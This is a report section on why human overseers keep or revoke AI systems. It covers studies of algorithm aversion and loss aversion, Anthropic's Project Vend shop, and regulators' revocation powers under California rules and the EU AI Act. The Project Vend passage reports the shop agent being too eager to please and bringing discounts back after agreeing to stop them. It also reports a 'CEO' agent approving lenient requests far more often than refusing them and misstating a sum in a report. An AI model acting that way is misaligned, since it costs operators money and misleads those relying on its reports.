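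How obvious a mistake is also affects how people react. Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman, in *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes* (2026), studied blatant mistakes, which even people with little expertise confidently recognise. In four experiments, people relied less on an algorithm after it made such mistakes. Equally large errors that were harder to spot reduced reliance less, both for a predictive model in an estimation task and for a large language model in a reasoning task. One of the experiments directly replicated an influential earlier study, and blatant mistakes seemed to contribute to people's aversion to the algorithm there too.

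In two of these experiments, participants could also see another person make a blatant mistake, and they avoided that person much as they avoided the algorithm. This casts doubt on the idea that people hold machines to a special standard. Perhaps algorithms make more of the mistakes that look foolish to people, such as when a driverless car enters a closed construction area, which almost any driver can see is wrong. If a subtler fault causes more injuries, an overseer who judges faults by how obvious they are will worry more about the less harmful one.

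Kotzian, Weißenberger and Prinz (2025), in *Not So Averse After All*, compared several possible mechanisms and found most support for selective attention. Their participants were more likely to notice a human forecaster's better performance than an algorithm's. This could help explain why people in the 2015 experiments who saw both sets of predictions did not follow the better one. If so, overseers who are shown the records of a system and its fallback also need someone to work out which did better and by how much.

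Kotzian and colleagues also found very little algorithm aversion overall. They gave people human and algorithmic information together and let them form a judgement from both, whereas earlier experimenters had typically asked people to give up their own forecast for the algorithm's. That all-or-nothing choice may explain some of the aversion in the older experiments. Overseers often face such a choice, although they can sometimes restrict a system instead of removing it.

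### When people stay with the algorithm

People care how well an algorithm performs. In two experiments described in *Understanding Algorithm Aversion* (2022), researchers varied the size of the errors, and aversion disappeared as the AI's errors became smaller or the human forecaster's became larger. Participants turned away from the AI when its error was larger than the error they expected from a human, not when it merely did worse than they had expected it to.

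That is close to the comparison an overseer should make, between the system and its fallback. But people compare the AI with the human they imagine. The participants in Study 3b who expected to rank 17 states correctly, and got 2, greatly overestimated their own accuracy. An overseer with no record of the caseworkers' errors could easily overestimate the caseworkers' accuracy too.

Many people prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's before they have seen the algorithm fail. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports six experiments in which people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The tasks included making estimates from a picture and forecasting the popularity of songs. Researchers asked to predict the result expected the opposite. The preference weakened when people chose between an algorithm's estimate and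 their own, or when they had expertise in forecasting.

These results fit the 2015 experiments better than the two names suggest, because 65% of the control group in Study 1 also chose the model. The preference before any failure is also risky, because an overseer who is too impressed by a system at first may adopt a poor one or monitor it too little, and then overreact when the first failure surprises them.

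Studies have disagreed about whether feedback turns people against algorithms. According to Harvey and De Baets (2025), in *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts*, people who forecast from several facts about a case prefer algorithms before they receive feedback on the outcomes and humans afterwards. Earlier studies had found the reverse when people forecast how a series of numbers, such as monthly sales, would continue. Harvey and De Baets suspected that the method caused the difference, since participants in the first kind of study chose between two forecasters, while those in the second adjusted their own forecast after receiving advice. The discrepancy disappeared when they had people choose between forecasters in the sales-type task. In a second experiment, they found that showing participants how accurate each kind of forecast was can eliminate the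 effect of feedback. Showing overseers the accuracy of both the AI system and its human alternative may therefore keep them from overreacting to individual errors.

In *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025) tested whether people read the same record differently when it belongs to a machine. They recruited 900 people and analysed the answers of 810, after leaving out the fastest and slowest. Each participant saw 24 records of eight outcomes, each a success or a failure, and said whether they would count on the next outcome being a success. Some participants believed the records showed stock-market predictions by AI models, while others believed they showed predictions by humans or the results of dice rolls.

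People did not give up on an AI sooner than on a human after a poor record, which counts against the idea that they learn more from a machine's failures than from a human's. They were 56 percentage points more likely to count on an AI after a mostly successful record than after a mostly failed one. For a human, the gap was 61 points. The difference between these gaps was not significant in a simple comparison, but in a more detailed statistical model, people reacted significantly more strongly to the human records. After mostly failures, they were slightly less willing to count on a human than on an AI in that model.

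At the end, though, Herold and colleagues asked everyone to choose between an AI and a human for one last round, and the 2015 pattern returned. About 82% of the people who had seen only dice chose the AI, as did the same share of those who had seen human records, compared with only about 57% of those who had seen AI records. The records in every group contained equal numbers of successes and failures, so seeing a mediocre record reduced support for the AI but not for the human. People can apparently judge an AI's prospects by the same standard as a human's and still be more willing to abandon it.

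There is still little evidence on generative AI. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 American adults an AI tool that attempted ten diagrams and made one, three or five errors. Participants could then bid for the chance to use the tool, and would receive $0.50 each time it produced the right diagram. The average bid was $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five.

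More errors reduced use, but surprisingly little. Someone who cared only about the expected payout, and who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the same rate, should have bid $0.45 after one error in ten and $0.25 after five. The four extra errors should therefore have lowered bids by 20 cents, but they lowered them by about 6. The low bids after one error may partly reflect caution or doubts about the instructions, which participants had to write themselves. Participants also had no human alternative, so the experiment measures how much people rely on the tool, not whether they prefer a person.

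Anthis and colleagues expected people to punish errors on simple diagrams more than errors on complex ones, because a tool that fails at easy things seems unpredictable. The average bids were $0.23 and $0.25, which was not a statistically significant difference. An exploratory analysis suggested a possible effect among people who rarely or never follow AI-related content. The result does not contradict the work on blatant mistakes, because participants here could see every error, whereas Müller-Trede and colleagues compared errors that were easy to notice with errors that were not.

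### Early errors, late errors and recovery

Herold and colleagues tested whether the order of successes and failures matters by including pairs of records with the same outcomes in reverse order. For both AI and human forecasters, the order made almost no difference on average, so early failures mattered no more than late ones when people could see what came after them. People in the AI group were slightly less willing to count on another success when the successes had come late, as if they thought the AI's luck would run out.

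In other experiments, by Reich and colleagues, participants trusted an algorithm that improved after early errors more than one with a steady 80% record. Reich and colleagues also describe a 2021 experiment by Berger and colleagues, in which participants forecast the number of calls to a call centre. Participants were more likely to rely on an algorithm if they had watched it improve over successive rounds.

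In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how perceived reliability recovers after a robot fails at the start. They analysed the responses of 326 people who watched videos of a robot arm meant to put a water bottle in the trash. Before each video, participants bet on either the robot or a coin toss, and lost $2 if their choice failed. The researchers combined each bet with the participant's confidence to give a score from −5 to 5. The first video showed a success, a failure, or a failure followed immediately by a success. The next two videos showed the robot succeeding.

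| First video | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| Robot pushes the bottle but fails to pick it up | −3.40 |
| Robot freezes for 15 seconds | −2.46 |
| Robot puts a marker pen in a mug | −1.68 |
| Robot throws away a stapler | −0.67 |
| Robot throws away a reusable flask | +0.19 |
| Robot succeeds | +1.31 |

After the later successes, people saw the robot as reliable again, whatever the first failure had been. A failure that the robot corrected in the same video had about the same effect as a plain success. The evidence that different kinds of failure affected people's judgments differently is weaker, because the difference was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests. People marked the robot down most for fumbling, which did no harm, and hardly at all for smoothly throwing away the wrong object, a ranking that would worry a safety engineer. Part of the reason is that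 42% of those who saw it discard the flask thought it had succeeded.

People may also gradually become less averse to an algorithm if they get regular feedback on its success rate, according to a 2021 experiment by Filiz and colleagues cited in *Choice Overload as an antidote to algorithm aversion* (2024). Feedback caused the aversion in the 2015 experiments, but those participants watched only 10 or 15 predictions, one at a time, before making a single binding choice. They received no feedback afterward, so those who had chosen to rely on their own predictions could not discover that the model was still doing better.

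Trust in a system can recover only if people keep seeing how it performs. In the robot experiment, everyone saw the two later successes, including those who had bet on the coin. The experiments on recovery therefore leave out the hot stove effect, and probably make lost trust look easier to regain than it would be after a revocation. They still suggest that an early failure need not do lasting harm to a system's reputation if the overseer restricts the system and keeps publishing its results.

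### Letting people adjust the output

People are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can change its answers. In three studies reported in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018), participants chose between their own forecasts and an algorithm's, and earned more for accuracy. Many more chose the algorithm when they could modify its forecasts, and they performed better as a result.

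The effect remained when the researchers let people make only very small changes to the forecast, and allowing larger changes did little to strengthen the effect. People seemed to want some control over the forecast, but not much. A tight limit also prevents users from spoiling a good forecast with a bad correction.

A public agency could let caseworkers correct a benefits program's answers within set bounds, which might make them less inclined to demand its removal after an error. But if the program has a serious fault, narrow bounds would stop caseworkers from correcting it, and their sense of control may delay a revocation that the agency ought to make. The agency should therefore record both the original answer and the correction to check which was right more often.

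### From laboratory subjects to overseers

Nearly all the participants in these experiments were deciding for themselves, with little at stake. The Wharton participants could earn up to $10 from their forecasts, and most online participants could earn far less. Reich and colleagues found no difference between high and low stakes, but participants in their high-stakes condition had only a 10% chance of receiving a poster of the artwork. We can learn little from this about how an official decides whether thousands of people will depend on a system.

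Overseers also have options that the participants lacked. They can take weeks to decide, ask statisticians to compare the system with the fallback, or restrict the system while they investigate. Harvey and De Baets's results suggest that a proper comparison could remove much of the bias. But overseers often learn of errors through complaints and news reports, which probably overrepresent the blatant mistakes that put people off most.

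Professional experience does not reliably stop people from rejecting useful decision aids. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a 1986 experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen in which people who knew more about the subject relied less on a forecasting rule and did worse. Graham and colleagues found in 2001 that 96% of American emergency physicians knew of the Ottawa Ankle Rule, a simple and highly effective aid for diagnosing fractures, but only 31% said they used it always or most of the time. The others may have had reasons other than seeing the rule fail. But in experiments by Müller-Trede and colleagues, greater expertise reduced the effect of blatant mistakes, perhaps because people who understand a task can judge an error by more than how foolish it looks.

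Researchers have also tested practising managers, including on whether being able to blame the adviser for a bad sales forecast changes how they follow advice. But a manager who accepts or rejects advice on one forecast is a user of the system rather than its overseer. None of the experiments described here involved regulators or anyone else with the authority to withdraw a working system from other people.

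Overseers who may have to justify their decision in public could weigh the evidence more carefully, but they could also be more tempted to revoke the system. Dietvorst and colleagues cite 2013 research by Shaffer and others that found people judge professionals more harshly for seeking advice from an algorithm than from a human. An official might therefore remove a system after a visible error, even while privately believing it is better than its fallback, because they expect the public to forgive a caseworker's mistake more readily than a machine's.

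## Tolerance for variance and delayed payoffs

An overseer who holds machines and people to the same standard may still reject the better performer if its results vary from month to month or its benefits arrive late. Three attitudes, often grouped together as risk aversion, can produce this choice, and they lead to different decisions about a system whose losses come first.

### Variance, losses and impatience

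People who dislike variance want results to stay close to the average. Loss-averse people feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. Impatient people value a benefit less the longer they must wait for it.

Suppose a claims-processing system will cost an agency $10 million more than its fallback in the first year, then save $4 million in each of the next four. Everyone knows these figures in advance. The agency gains $6 million over five years. The table shows, in millions of dollars, what the system is worth to each of three overseers, and what it would be worth if the four good years came before the bad one.

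| Overseer | Loss in the first year | Loss in the last year |
|---|---|---|
| Dislikes only variance | +6 | +6 |
| Counts every losing year double | −4 | −4 |
| Discounts the future by 30% a year | −1.3 | +7.8 |

The first overseer, who dislikes variance, keeps the system because its payoffs are certain. The second rejects it regardless of the order of the years. The order matters only to the impatient overseer, who would accept the system at any discount rate below about 22%.

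Impatience can be reasonable here. If the developer is likely to replace the system within two years, the agency may never collect the savings expected in years four and five. Loss aversion is harder to defend, because the second overseer gives up $6 million to avoid one bad annual report.

### How the review interval can decide the matter

The second overseer might have kept the system if they had judged all five years together. Loss aversion does the most harm when people judge results over short periods, a combination that the economists Shlomo Benartzi and Richard Thaler named *myopic loss aversion* in 1995. They wanted to explain why investors held so many bonds when American shares had returned roughly 8% a year after inflation over the previous century, and nearly riskless securities about 1%. They argued that investors check their shares too often and so see too many losses.

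If a system gains an average of 1% a month over its fallback, with a standard deviation of 5%, and monthly results are independent and normally distributed, it does worse than the fallback in 42% of months but only 24% of years. Over a year, the average gain grows to 12%, 12 times the monthly figure, while the standard deviation grows only by the square root of 12, to 17.3%, because good and bad months partly cancel out.

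If losses count double, the value of a review is the average net gain minus the average loss. Profitable periods count as zero in the average loss. For a monthly review, the average loss is 1.53 points, so the value is 1 − 1.53, or about −0.5. For a yearly review, the average loss is 2.5 points and the value is 12 − 2.5, or +9.5.

| Review interval | Chance that a review shows a loss | Value per review | Value per year |
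|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 42% | −0.5 | −6.4 |
| Two months | 39% | +0.1 | +0.4 |
| Three months | 36% | +0.8 | +3.4 |
| One year | 24% | +9.5 | +9.5 |

The system is the same in every row, but an overseer would revoke it if they reviewed it monthly and keep it if they reviewed it quarterly. A monthly reviewer rejects the system if they weigh losses more than 1.65 times as heavily as gains. For a yearly reviewer, the threshold is 5.8 times.

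A dislike of variance alone would not have this effect. If months are independent, the expected total and its variance both grow in proportion to time, so a system with too much variance for a monthly reviewer also has too much for a yearly one. The effect also differs from the false alarms that arise when an overseer keeps checking a system of unknown quality, because the overseer in this example knows the true average and still rejects the system.

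Longer intervals also delay the removal of a bad system, as the city agency's year-end rule did. An agency can limit the delay by having staff check for serious failures every day, while giving the person who decides whether to keep the system only quarterly or annual totals.

### Do people really behave this way?

Gneezy and Potters (1997), in *An Experiment on Risk Taking and Evaluation Periods*, gave Dutch students an equal sum of money in each of nine rounds and let them bet any part of it. A bet had a one-in-three chance of winning two and a half times the stake and otherwise lost the stake, for an average gain of about 17%. One group, which placed its bets round by round, bet 50.5% of its money. The other, which fixed its bets for three rounds at a time and learned the three results together, bet 67.4%.

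Haigh and List (2002), in *Do Professional Traders Exhibit Myopic Loss Aversion?*, show how loss aversion could produce that gap. A person who judges one round at a time accepts the bet only if they weigh losses less than 1.25 times as much as gains. Over three rounds, the chance of losing the whole stake falls from 67% to 30%, and the threshold rises to 1.56. A person who weighs losses between 1.25 and 1.56 times as much as gains would therefore refuse a single round but accept three rounds judged together.

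In *The Effect of Myopia and Loss Aversion on Risk Taking* (1997), Thaler, Tversky and colleagues had people invest repeatedly and learn the returns from experience. Those who received the most frequent feedback took the least risk and earned the least money. When the researchers raised every payoff by the same amount so that none was a loss, people took more risk. The increase left the variance unchanged, so the result points to a dislike of losses.

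Haigh and List expected professionals to do better. They recruited 54 floor traders from the Chicago Board of Trade, most with years of experience, and ran the Gneezy and Potters game at four times the student stakes. The traders bet about 45 units out of 100 when they saw the results after every round and about 75 when they saw three rounds together. American students bet 50.9 and 62.5 in the same conditions. The professionals were more sensitive to the review interval than the students, which suggests that experience may not make overseers immune to this effect.

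In a field experiment, Larson, List and Metcalfe (2016, *Can Myopic Loss Aversion Explain the Equity Premium Puzzle?*) invited currency traders to try a new trading platform for two weeks without telling them it was an experiment. Some traders saw prices change every second and others every four hours, but all could trade whenever they liked. This separated the effect of how often traders saw results from the effect of being locked into a decision, which Gneezy and Potters had varied together. Near the end, traders who saw updates every four hours held 36.4% of their money in the risky fund, compared with 27.4% for those who saw them every second. Their profits over the whole period were also 53% higher.

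The profit figure calls for caution because Larson and colleagues had designed the fund to rise, so traders who held more of it were bound to earn more. In one unusual week it rose so much that the average return over the experiment was 236%. The analysis also covers only about 150 traders, because many who signed up never logged in.

The most serious challenge came from Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2016), in *Does Aggregated Returns Disclosure Increase Portfolio Risk-Taking?* They gave 597 American adults $325 each to divide among four real mutual funds for a year, and paid half to look at their returns weekly and half every six months. The two groups held about the same share of their money in stocks. In a second experiment, the researchers first reproduced the laboratory effect with the original bet. The effect disappeared when they changed the bet's outcomes from +250% and −100% to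 +25% and −10%, and also when they kept the original bet but made people wait a week or more for their results.

Schwaiger, Strucks and Zeisberger (2024), in *The Consequences of Narrow Framing for Risk-Taking*, suspected that earlier studies had been too small to detect a weaker effect. They tested 2,245 students under six sets of conditions, including the milder returns, gains that accumulated over time and a horizon of 30 rounds. In all six, students took more risk if they made decisions and received feedback less often. The effects were small to medium, from 0.27 to 0.45 standard deviations. Under the most realistic conditions, these students put 12 percentage points more of the available money at risk.

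That largely answers the objection about mild returns, but not the one about delay. Students in the new study finished in about ten minutes, whereas an overseer of an AI system gets results over weeks or months, as the people in the year-long study did. Myopic loss aversion is well established for quick repeated choices, but the evidence is limited and mixed for decisions made at the pace of a government agency.

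There is another reason myopic loss aversion may not apply to revocation. Klos (2013), in *Myopic loss aversion*, reports that Moher and Koehler reproduced the original effect but did not find it when people faced a series of similar rather than identical bets, or had to pick one of two bets instead of dividing their money. Overseers usually face a choice between two options, keeping or revoking the system, and no two months of its operation are identical.

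Klos also found an easy way to reduce the problem. He offered students a gamble with an even chance of winning $2,000 or losing $500, played five times. Of those who read that description, 75% accepted, compared with 92% of those who read the combined odds for all five plays. But when he asked other students to write down how much money the gamble was worth to them, their answers were almost the same under both descriptions, a little under 3,000 euros. Naming a figure probably made people think about the total. An overseer could do the same by writing down what a system is worth over the next year before voting on whether to keep it.

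### Dismissal after a bad run

Pension funds provide many real examples of this type of decision. The organisations that run them, called plan sponsors, hire outside firms to invest the money and dismiss firms that disappoint them. *The Selection and Termination of Investment Management Firms by Plan Sponsors* (Goyal and Wahal, 2008) examined the choices of about 3,400 sponsors between 1994 and 2003.

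Sponsors hired firms that had recently beaten their benchmarks by a wide margin, but the excess returns vanished after the hiring. Sponsors often, though not always, dismissed firms for poor returns, and the dismissed firms went on to earn excess returns of about zero, or in some cases positive ones. Goyal and Wahal also found that sponsors who replaced one firm with another would have earned about as much by staying with the old firm.

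The likely reason is luck. If many firms of similar skill invest for three years, some will have poor records by chance, and those firms' next three years will be ordinary on average. A sponsor who replaces an unlucky firm with a lucky one pays to move the money and gains nothing. Still, Goyal and Wahal did not find that dismissal made returns much worse, so their study is stronger evidence that switching wastes effort than that it causes heavy losses.

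How far this carries over to AI depends on the kind of loss. Monthly savings from a claims system owe a lot to luck, as investment returns do. But a driverless car that fails to recognise a closed lane will probably fail the same way again, so its record is unlikely to return to average until the developer fixes the fault.

Overseers also have to think about how other people will judge them. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked students to rate decisions whose results they already knew. In one case, a surgeon operated on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve his pain and lengthen his life, but 8% of patients die from it. Students rated the thinking behind the decision higher when the man lived than when he died, although they knew everything the surgeon had known. The students who were asked agreed that the result should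 not affect their rating.

A bad result is normally some evidence of a bad decision, because outsiders don't know what the decider knew. Baron and Hershey gave students all the relevant facts, and the students still rated decisions as worse when the results were bad. This bias puts pressure on an official who keeps a promising system, because if the system then causes harm, people will think the official reasoned badly. Revoking the system is safer for the official, since nobody sees how it would have performed.

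### Overseers can also be too patient

All of this suggests that overseers give up too soon. But in other experiments, people have held on to failing projects, which psychologists call escalation of commitment.

In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), the organisational psychologist Barry Staw had 240 business students play an executive who allocates research money at a struggling company. Some first chose which of two divisions should receive $10 million. They then saw five years of results, good or bad, and divided another $20 million between the divisions. Others made only the second decision, and learned that a previous executive had made the first. Students who had picked a division themselves and seen it do badly gave it an average of about $13 million of the new money. The other groups gave the division chosen first an average of between $8 million and $10 million.

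In Staw's experiment, the students who invested most were those with a failure of their own to justify. An agency head who bought an AI system, defended its budget and promised savings is in the same position after a bad first year. If Staw's result holds for overseers, that agency head could keep the system too long, while a successor looking at the same record could drop it without regret. This is a good argument for giving the review to someone who did not approve the purchase. However, Staw's students risked no real money and had nobody to answer to, and an official who expects public blame may be more inclined to drop the system than to defend it.

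*People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains Because They Have Diminishing Sensitivity to Forecasting Error* (Dietvorst and Bharti, 2020) reports nine studies with 4,820 participants. Each additional unit of error bothered people less than the one before. When nobody could predict an outcome well, people therefore preferred the forecaster with the better chance of a nearly perfect answer, even if that forecaster was worse on average. With other things equal, they favoured the one whose performance varied more, which also counts against the idea that overseers dislike variance.

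For example, one forecaster might always miss by 20 points, while another is exactly right half the time and misses by 44 the other half, for an average error of 22. If displeasure grows with the square root of the error, a miss of 44 feels only about one and a half times as bad as a miss of 20. The erratic forecaster then causes about a quarter less displeasure on average, despite being less accurate.

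In many jobs, human forecasters are more erratic than statistical models. A model's forecasts are consistently middling, while an experienced caseworker's are sometimes excellent and sometimes far off. An overseer who revokes the model may therefore be giving up the steadier forecaster, a decision that a dislike of variance can't explain.

The two lines of research fit together better if we consider what people compare the system's results with. People who compare them with the fallback see good months and bad months, so loss aversion applies. If the comparison is with perfection, every result is a loss, and people who face only losses are often willing to gamble because a gamble offers a chance of escaping them.

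Whether a longer review interval helps also depends on what the overseer compares the results with. In the earlier example, a year-end total helps the system because gains offset losses. A robotaxi regulator who counts only injuries has no gains to offset them, so a yearly report contains more injuries than a monthly one. To benefit from the longer interval, the regulator needs an estimate of how many injuries human drivers would have caused over the same miles.

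Diminishing sensitivity to the size of errors is especially dangerous when a few errors cause most of the harm. If the erratic forecaster's large errors are missed tumours, an overseer who hardly distinguishes a bad error from a terrible one will keep the wrong doctor or machine. In such cases, overseers would decide better if they disliked variance more.

### Rewarding people for trying something new

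An overseer often relies on someone else, such as a department manager or a supplier, to make a new system work. Whether that person takes a sensible risk depends on what happens to them if the system fails at first. Gustavo Manso's *Motivating Innovation* (2011) models this as a two-armed bandit problem, in which a hired worker chooses between a familiar method and an untried one. The untried method is less likely to succeed in the first period, but if it succeeds, the worker learns something valuable for the second.

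Suppose a manager's usual method succeeds in half of all years. A new AI system will either succeed every year or never, with a 35% chance that it works. Over two years, the usual method produces an expected 1.0 successes. Trying the AI in the first year and going back to the usual method if it fails produces 0.35 × 2 + 0.65 × 0.5, or 1.025, so trying it is slightly better for the organisation.

The manager's choice depends on how the organisation treats a failure in the first year. The table gives the number of bonuses the manager can expect under three arrangements.

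| What the manager faces | Usual method | Trying the AI |
|---|---|---|
| A bonus for each successful year | 1.0 | 1.025 |
| The same, with dismissal after a failed first year | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| A bonus for success in the second year only | 0.50 | 0.675 |

The threat of dismissal after one bad year is enough to make the manager stay with the old method. A bonus tied only to the second year makes the AI clearly more attractive, because an early failure carries no penalty and early learning can raise the bonus. Manso's general result is that the best way to motivate such exploration is to tolerate or even reward early failure and to pay well for later success.

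Ederer and Manso tested the idea in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (2013). Participants ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 periods, choosing its location, recipe and price. They started with a description of a strategy that worked fairly well, but a better one existed at another location. Some received a fixed wage, some a share of profits in every period, and some a share of profits in the last ten periods only. The last group explored more and was more likely to find a better strategy. In other versions, participants could lose the job halfway through if early profits were low. This threat reduced exploration, and promising participants a payment if they were dismissed partly restored it.

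In this model, tolerance covers only early failures, while the manager is learning, and depends on later success. A manager who learned nothing from a bad first year would earn no bonus in the second. People on the fixed wage in the experiment weren't penalized for failure either, but they had less reason to find anything better.

Tolerance for early losses can influence people's choices only if the overseer announces it beforehand, and the overseer must then keep the promise when losses arrive. An agency head can do this by telling a department it may run over budget for 12 months. It is much harder for a regulator, who cannot promise a company that the first few injuries will have no consequences. This problem did not arise in the lemonade experiment, where a bad decision lost only imaginary customers. A regulator can instead state in advance which failures would end a trial and which would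 only require a repair, so that a supplier knows it won't automatically lose its permit over an ordinary early problem.

### A shop that lost money and stayed open

In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the vending-machine experiment that Gardhouse and colleagues recount, an AI system lost money early and stayed in use. Anthropic ran the experiment with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems. In the first phase, in spring 2025, the shop consisted of a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. A version of Claude nicknamed Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over the office chat system, while people did the physical work.

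Claudius found suppliers quickly and refused orders for dangerous items, but it ran the shop poorly. Anthropic reported that it ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online. It gave a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who made up nearly all of its customers, then agreed to stop offering discount codes but brought them back within days. The shop's value fell most steeply when Claudius bought many metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid.

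Anthropic wrote that it would not hire Claudius if it were entering the vending business, but it kept the project going because it wanted to learn what an AI agent could do. It had learned a good deal from a month of mistakes. Its staff also thought they could fix the causes of most of the failures, such as a lack of business software and a model too eager to please.

In the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer models replaced the original one. Claudius got a customer database, better web search and a record of what each item had cost. It now had to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. The "CEO" agent set Claudius's targets, and a third agent sold branded clothing.

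| | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5 |
| Locations | San Francisco | San Francisco, New York, London |
| Financial result | Lost money overall | Few losing weeks by the end |
| Discounts | Frequent, many after haggling | About 80% fewer after the CEO arrived |
| Free items | Some, including a metal cube | About half as many after the CEO arrived |

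The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* called the AI profitable. Anthropic was more guarded, and joked that the business was expanding abroad before it could reliably profit on even its most popular items. Anthropic's published account shows weekly profits only in a chart. The few exact sums are in a message from the CEO agent, which reported $2,649.20 in revenue, not profit, towards a quarterly target of $15,000. The message also gave the remaining gap as $12,287.25 instead of $12,350.80.

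The CEO's contribution was doubtful. Discounts fell, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both gave up the full price of a sale. The CEO approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic thought the business might have improved in spite of the CEO, and gave more credit to the checking procedures. Anthropic also noticed that employees had grown tired of haggling, so the customers' behavior had changed as well as the shop's.

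Anthropic's patience seems to have worked, but the case does not show that the original system would have recovered if Anthropic had only waited. Claudius did not reliably learn from its mistakes in the first phase. The shop improved after Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the procedures, which is closer to replacing a system in stages than to retaining it. An overseer facing a losing system should therefore ask who will change what, and by when, because without a plan the losses may continue into a second year.

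A real operator would also lose far more by being this patient. The sums were trivial for a company of Anthropic's size, and even an embarrassing failure gave it something to publish. The customers were mostly its own employees, some of whom tried to trick the shop for fun and lost nothing when it made a mistake. A person approved every purchase, and Anthropic says the agents still needed a great deal of human help. No one ran a comparable shop with a human manager, so there is no record of how well that alternative would have done.

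A vending company that depends on its machines for income could not treat what it learned from a bad quarter as a return on its money. It would have to weigh the same losses against wages, rent and the customers who might not come back. It would also need a supplier it could rely on for newer models like those that arrived during Anthropic's experiment. Dropping Claudius after the first month could have been the right decision for such a company, even if it had foreseen the improvement, because it could have hired a person for a year and tried the better version later.

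## Regulators: their powers and what they have done

Anthropic could keep its shop open because it judged that the lessons were worth the losses. A regulator has less freedom because it needs a legal ground to revoke a system, usually that the system is hazardous. The law seldom requires anyone to check whether the fallback is more hazardous, so a regulator can apply its rules correctly and still remove the safer system.

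### California's rules on driverless cars

A company needs a deployment permit from the California Department of Motor Vehicles to offer driverless cars to the public in the state. The department must grant one if the company files the required documents and has tested enough to satisfy the department that its driving system "does not pose an unreasonable risk of accident, death, injury, or exacerbating injury".

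To add a new type of road later, the company must submit an updated safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe. Most companies must also drive at least 25,000 test miles in the conditions where they plan to operate. At the rates in *Driving to Safety*, human drivers would average about 0.05 reported crashes over that distance. The test miles can reveal gross faults but are too few to show whether the cars crash less often than people do.

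Once the cars are in service, the DMV can suspend, restrict or cancel a permit, normally with 30 days' written notice. (The rules call cancellation "revocation", a word this report uses more broadly.) The grounds include lapsed insurance, misleading information, missed reports and any good cause to find an "unreasonable risk" of the kind quoted above.

The California DMV can also act immediately, on a shorter list of grounds. These include misrepresentation of safety information, an open federal recall of the driving system, and a finding, "based upon the performance of the vehicles", that deploying them "poses an imminent hazard". The department announced the amendments that introduced this last test on 28 April in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). It replaced a test that the vehicles were "not safe for the public's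 operation". Neither wording includes a crash rate or any other number, though "imminent hazard" sounds more urgent.

The amendments also added partial restrictions to the rules. The older rule, *Suspension or Revocation of Permit* in the California Code of Regulations, provided for suspending or revoking a permit. The DMV can now take "incremental enforcement measures" when "the circumstances do not require a full suspension or revocation". It can reduce the fleet, shorten its hours, require a test driver in the car, or narrow the conditions in which the cars operate, such as area, road type or weather. The Robot Report also lists limits on speed. If the DMV finds an imminent hazard, it can impose any of these restrictions immediately.

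None of these provisions mentions human drivers. A company could argue that a risk is not "unreasonable" if the human drivers it replaces pose a greater one, but this argument is harder to make under the term "imminent hazard." A company that receives an immediate order can request a hearing within five days. The DMV must hold the hearing within 21 days of the request, and the order stays in force in the meantime. The director, or an officer the director appoints from the DMV's staff, may consider only the grounds listed in the rules. If the order is a suspension, the company must show why it should not continue. A favorable comparison with human drivers would help the company only if the director or officer agreed that it was relevant to one of those grounds.

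To have a restriction lifted, the company submits data describing how it has addressed the deficiencies that led to the restriction. Once the department is satisfied, it "shall lift" the restriction. The decision therefore depends on whether the company has fixed the particular fault, not on whether the system is better or worse than its fallback.

The DMV does collect a good deal of information about the cars. According to Inside Global Tech, police officers have been able since July 2026 to issue a notice when they see a driverless car commit an alleged traffic violation. The company must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer asks for a priority review. The DMV can also demand information after a credible report on "publicly accessible platforms", so a viral video can start an inquiry. Companies report their crashes and, every quarter, the miles each vehicle drove,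 which is enough to calculate a fleet's crash rate. But the mileage rule does not mention a breakdown by road type, and none of these rules produces matching figures for human drivers.

### The EU's AI Act

Four articles of the AI Act matter most for revocation. They place duties on the company that made a system and the organisation that uses it, and give powers to national authorities and the European Commission.

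| Article | Who acts | When | What they must or may do | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Provider of a high-risk system | It has reason to think the system breaks the Act | Must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| 26 | Deployer of a high-risk system | It has reason to think that normal use may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights | Must suspend use and inform the provider and the authority | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
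| 79 | National market surveillance authority | It evaluates a risky system and finds that it breaks the Act | Must order correction, withdrawal or recall within 15 working days at most, and restrict or ban the system itself if the company does not comply | 2 August 2026 |
| 93 | European Commission | It considers action necessary for a general-purpose model | May request compliance or, over a serious systemic risk, mitigation; may also request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model | 2 August 2026 |

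The Digital Omnibus on AI set the later dates. The 2027 date covers sensitive uses such as hiring and law enforcement, and the 2028 date covers AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. National authorities can already use Article 79, but they will find few breaches by high-risk systems before the main requirements for those systems apply. Article 93 has more immediate effect because the duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025 and the Commission can fine a provider that ignores its request.

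The Act takes its definition of risk from the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance, under which a product presents a risk if it could harm people more than is reasonable and acceptable for its purpose and normal use. As in California, the word "reasonable" permits a comparison with the fallback but does not require one.

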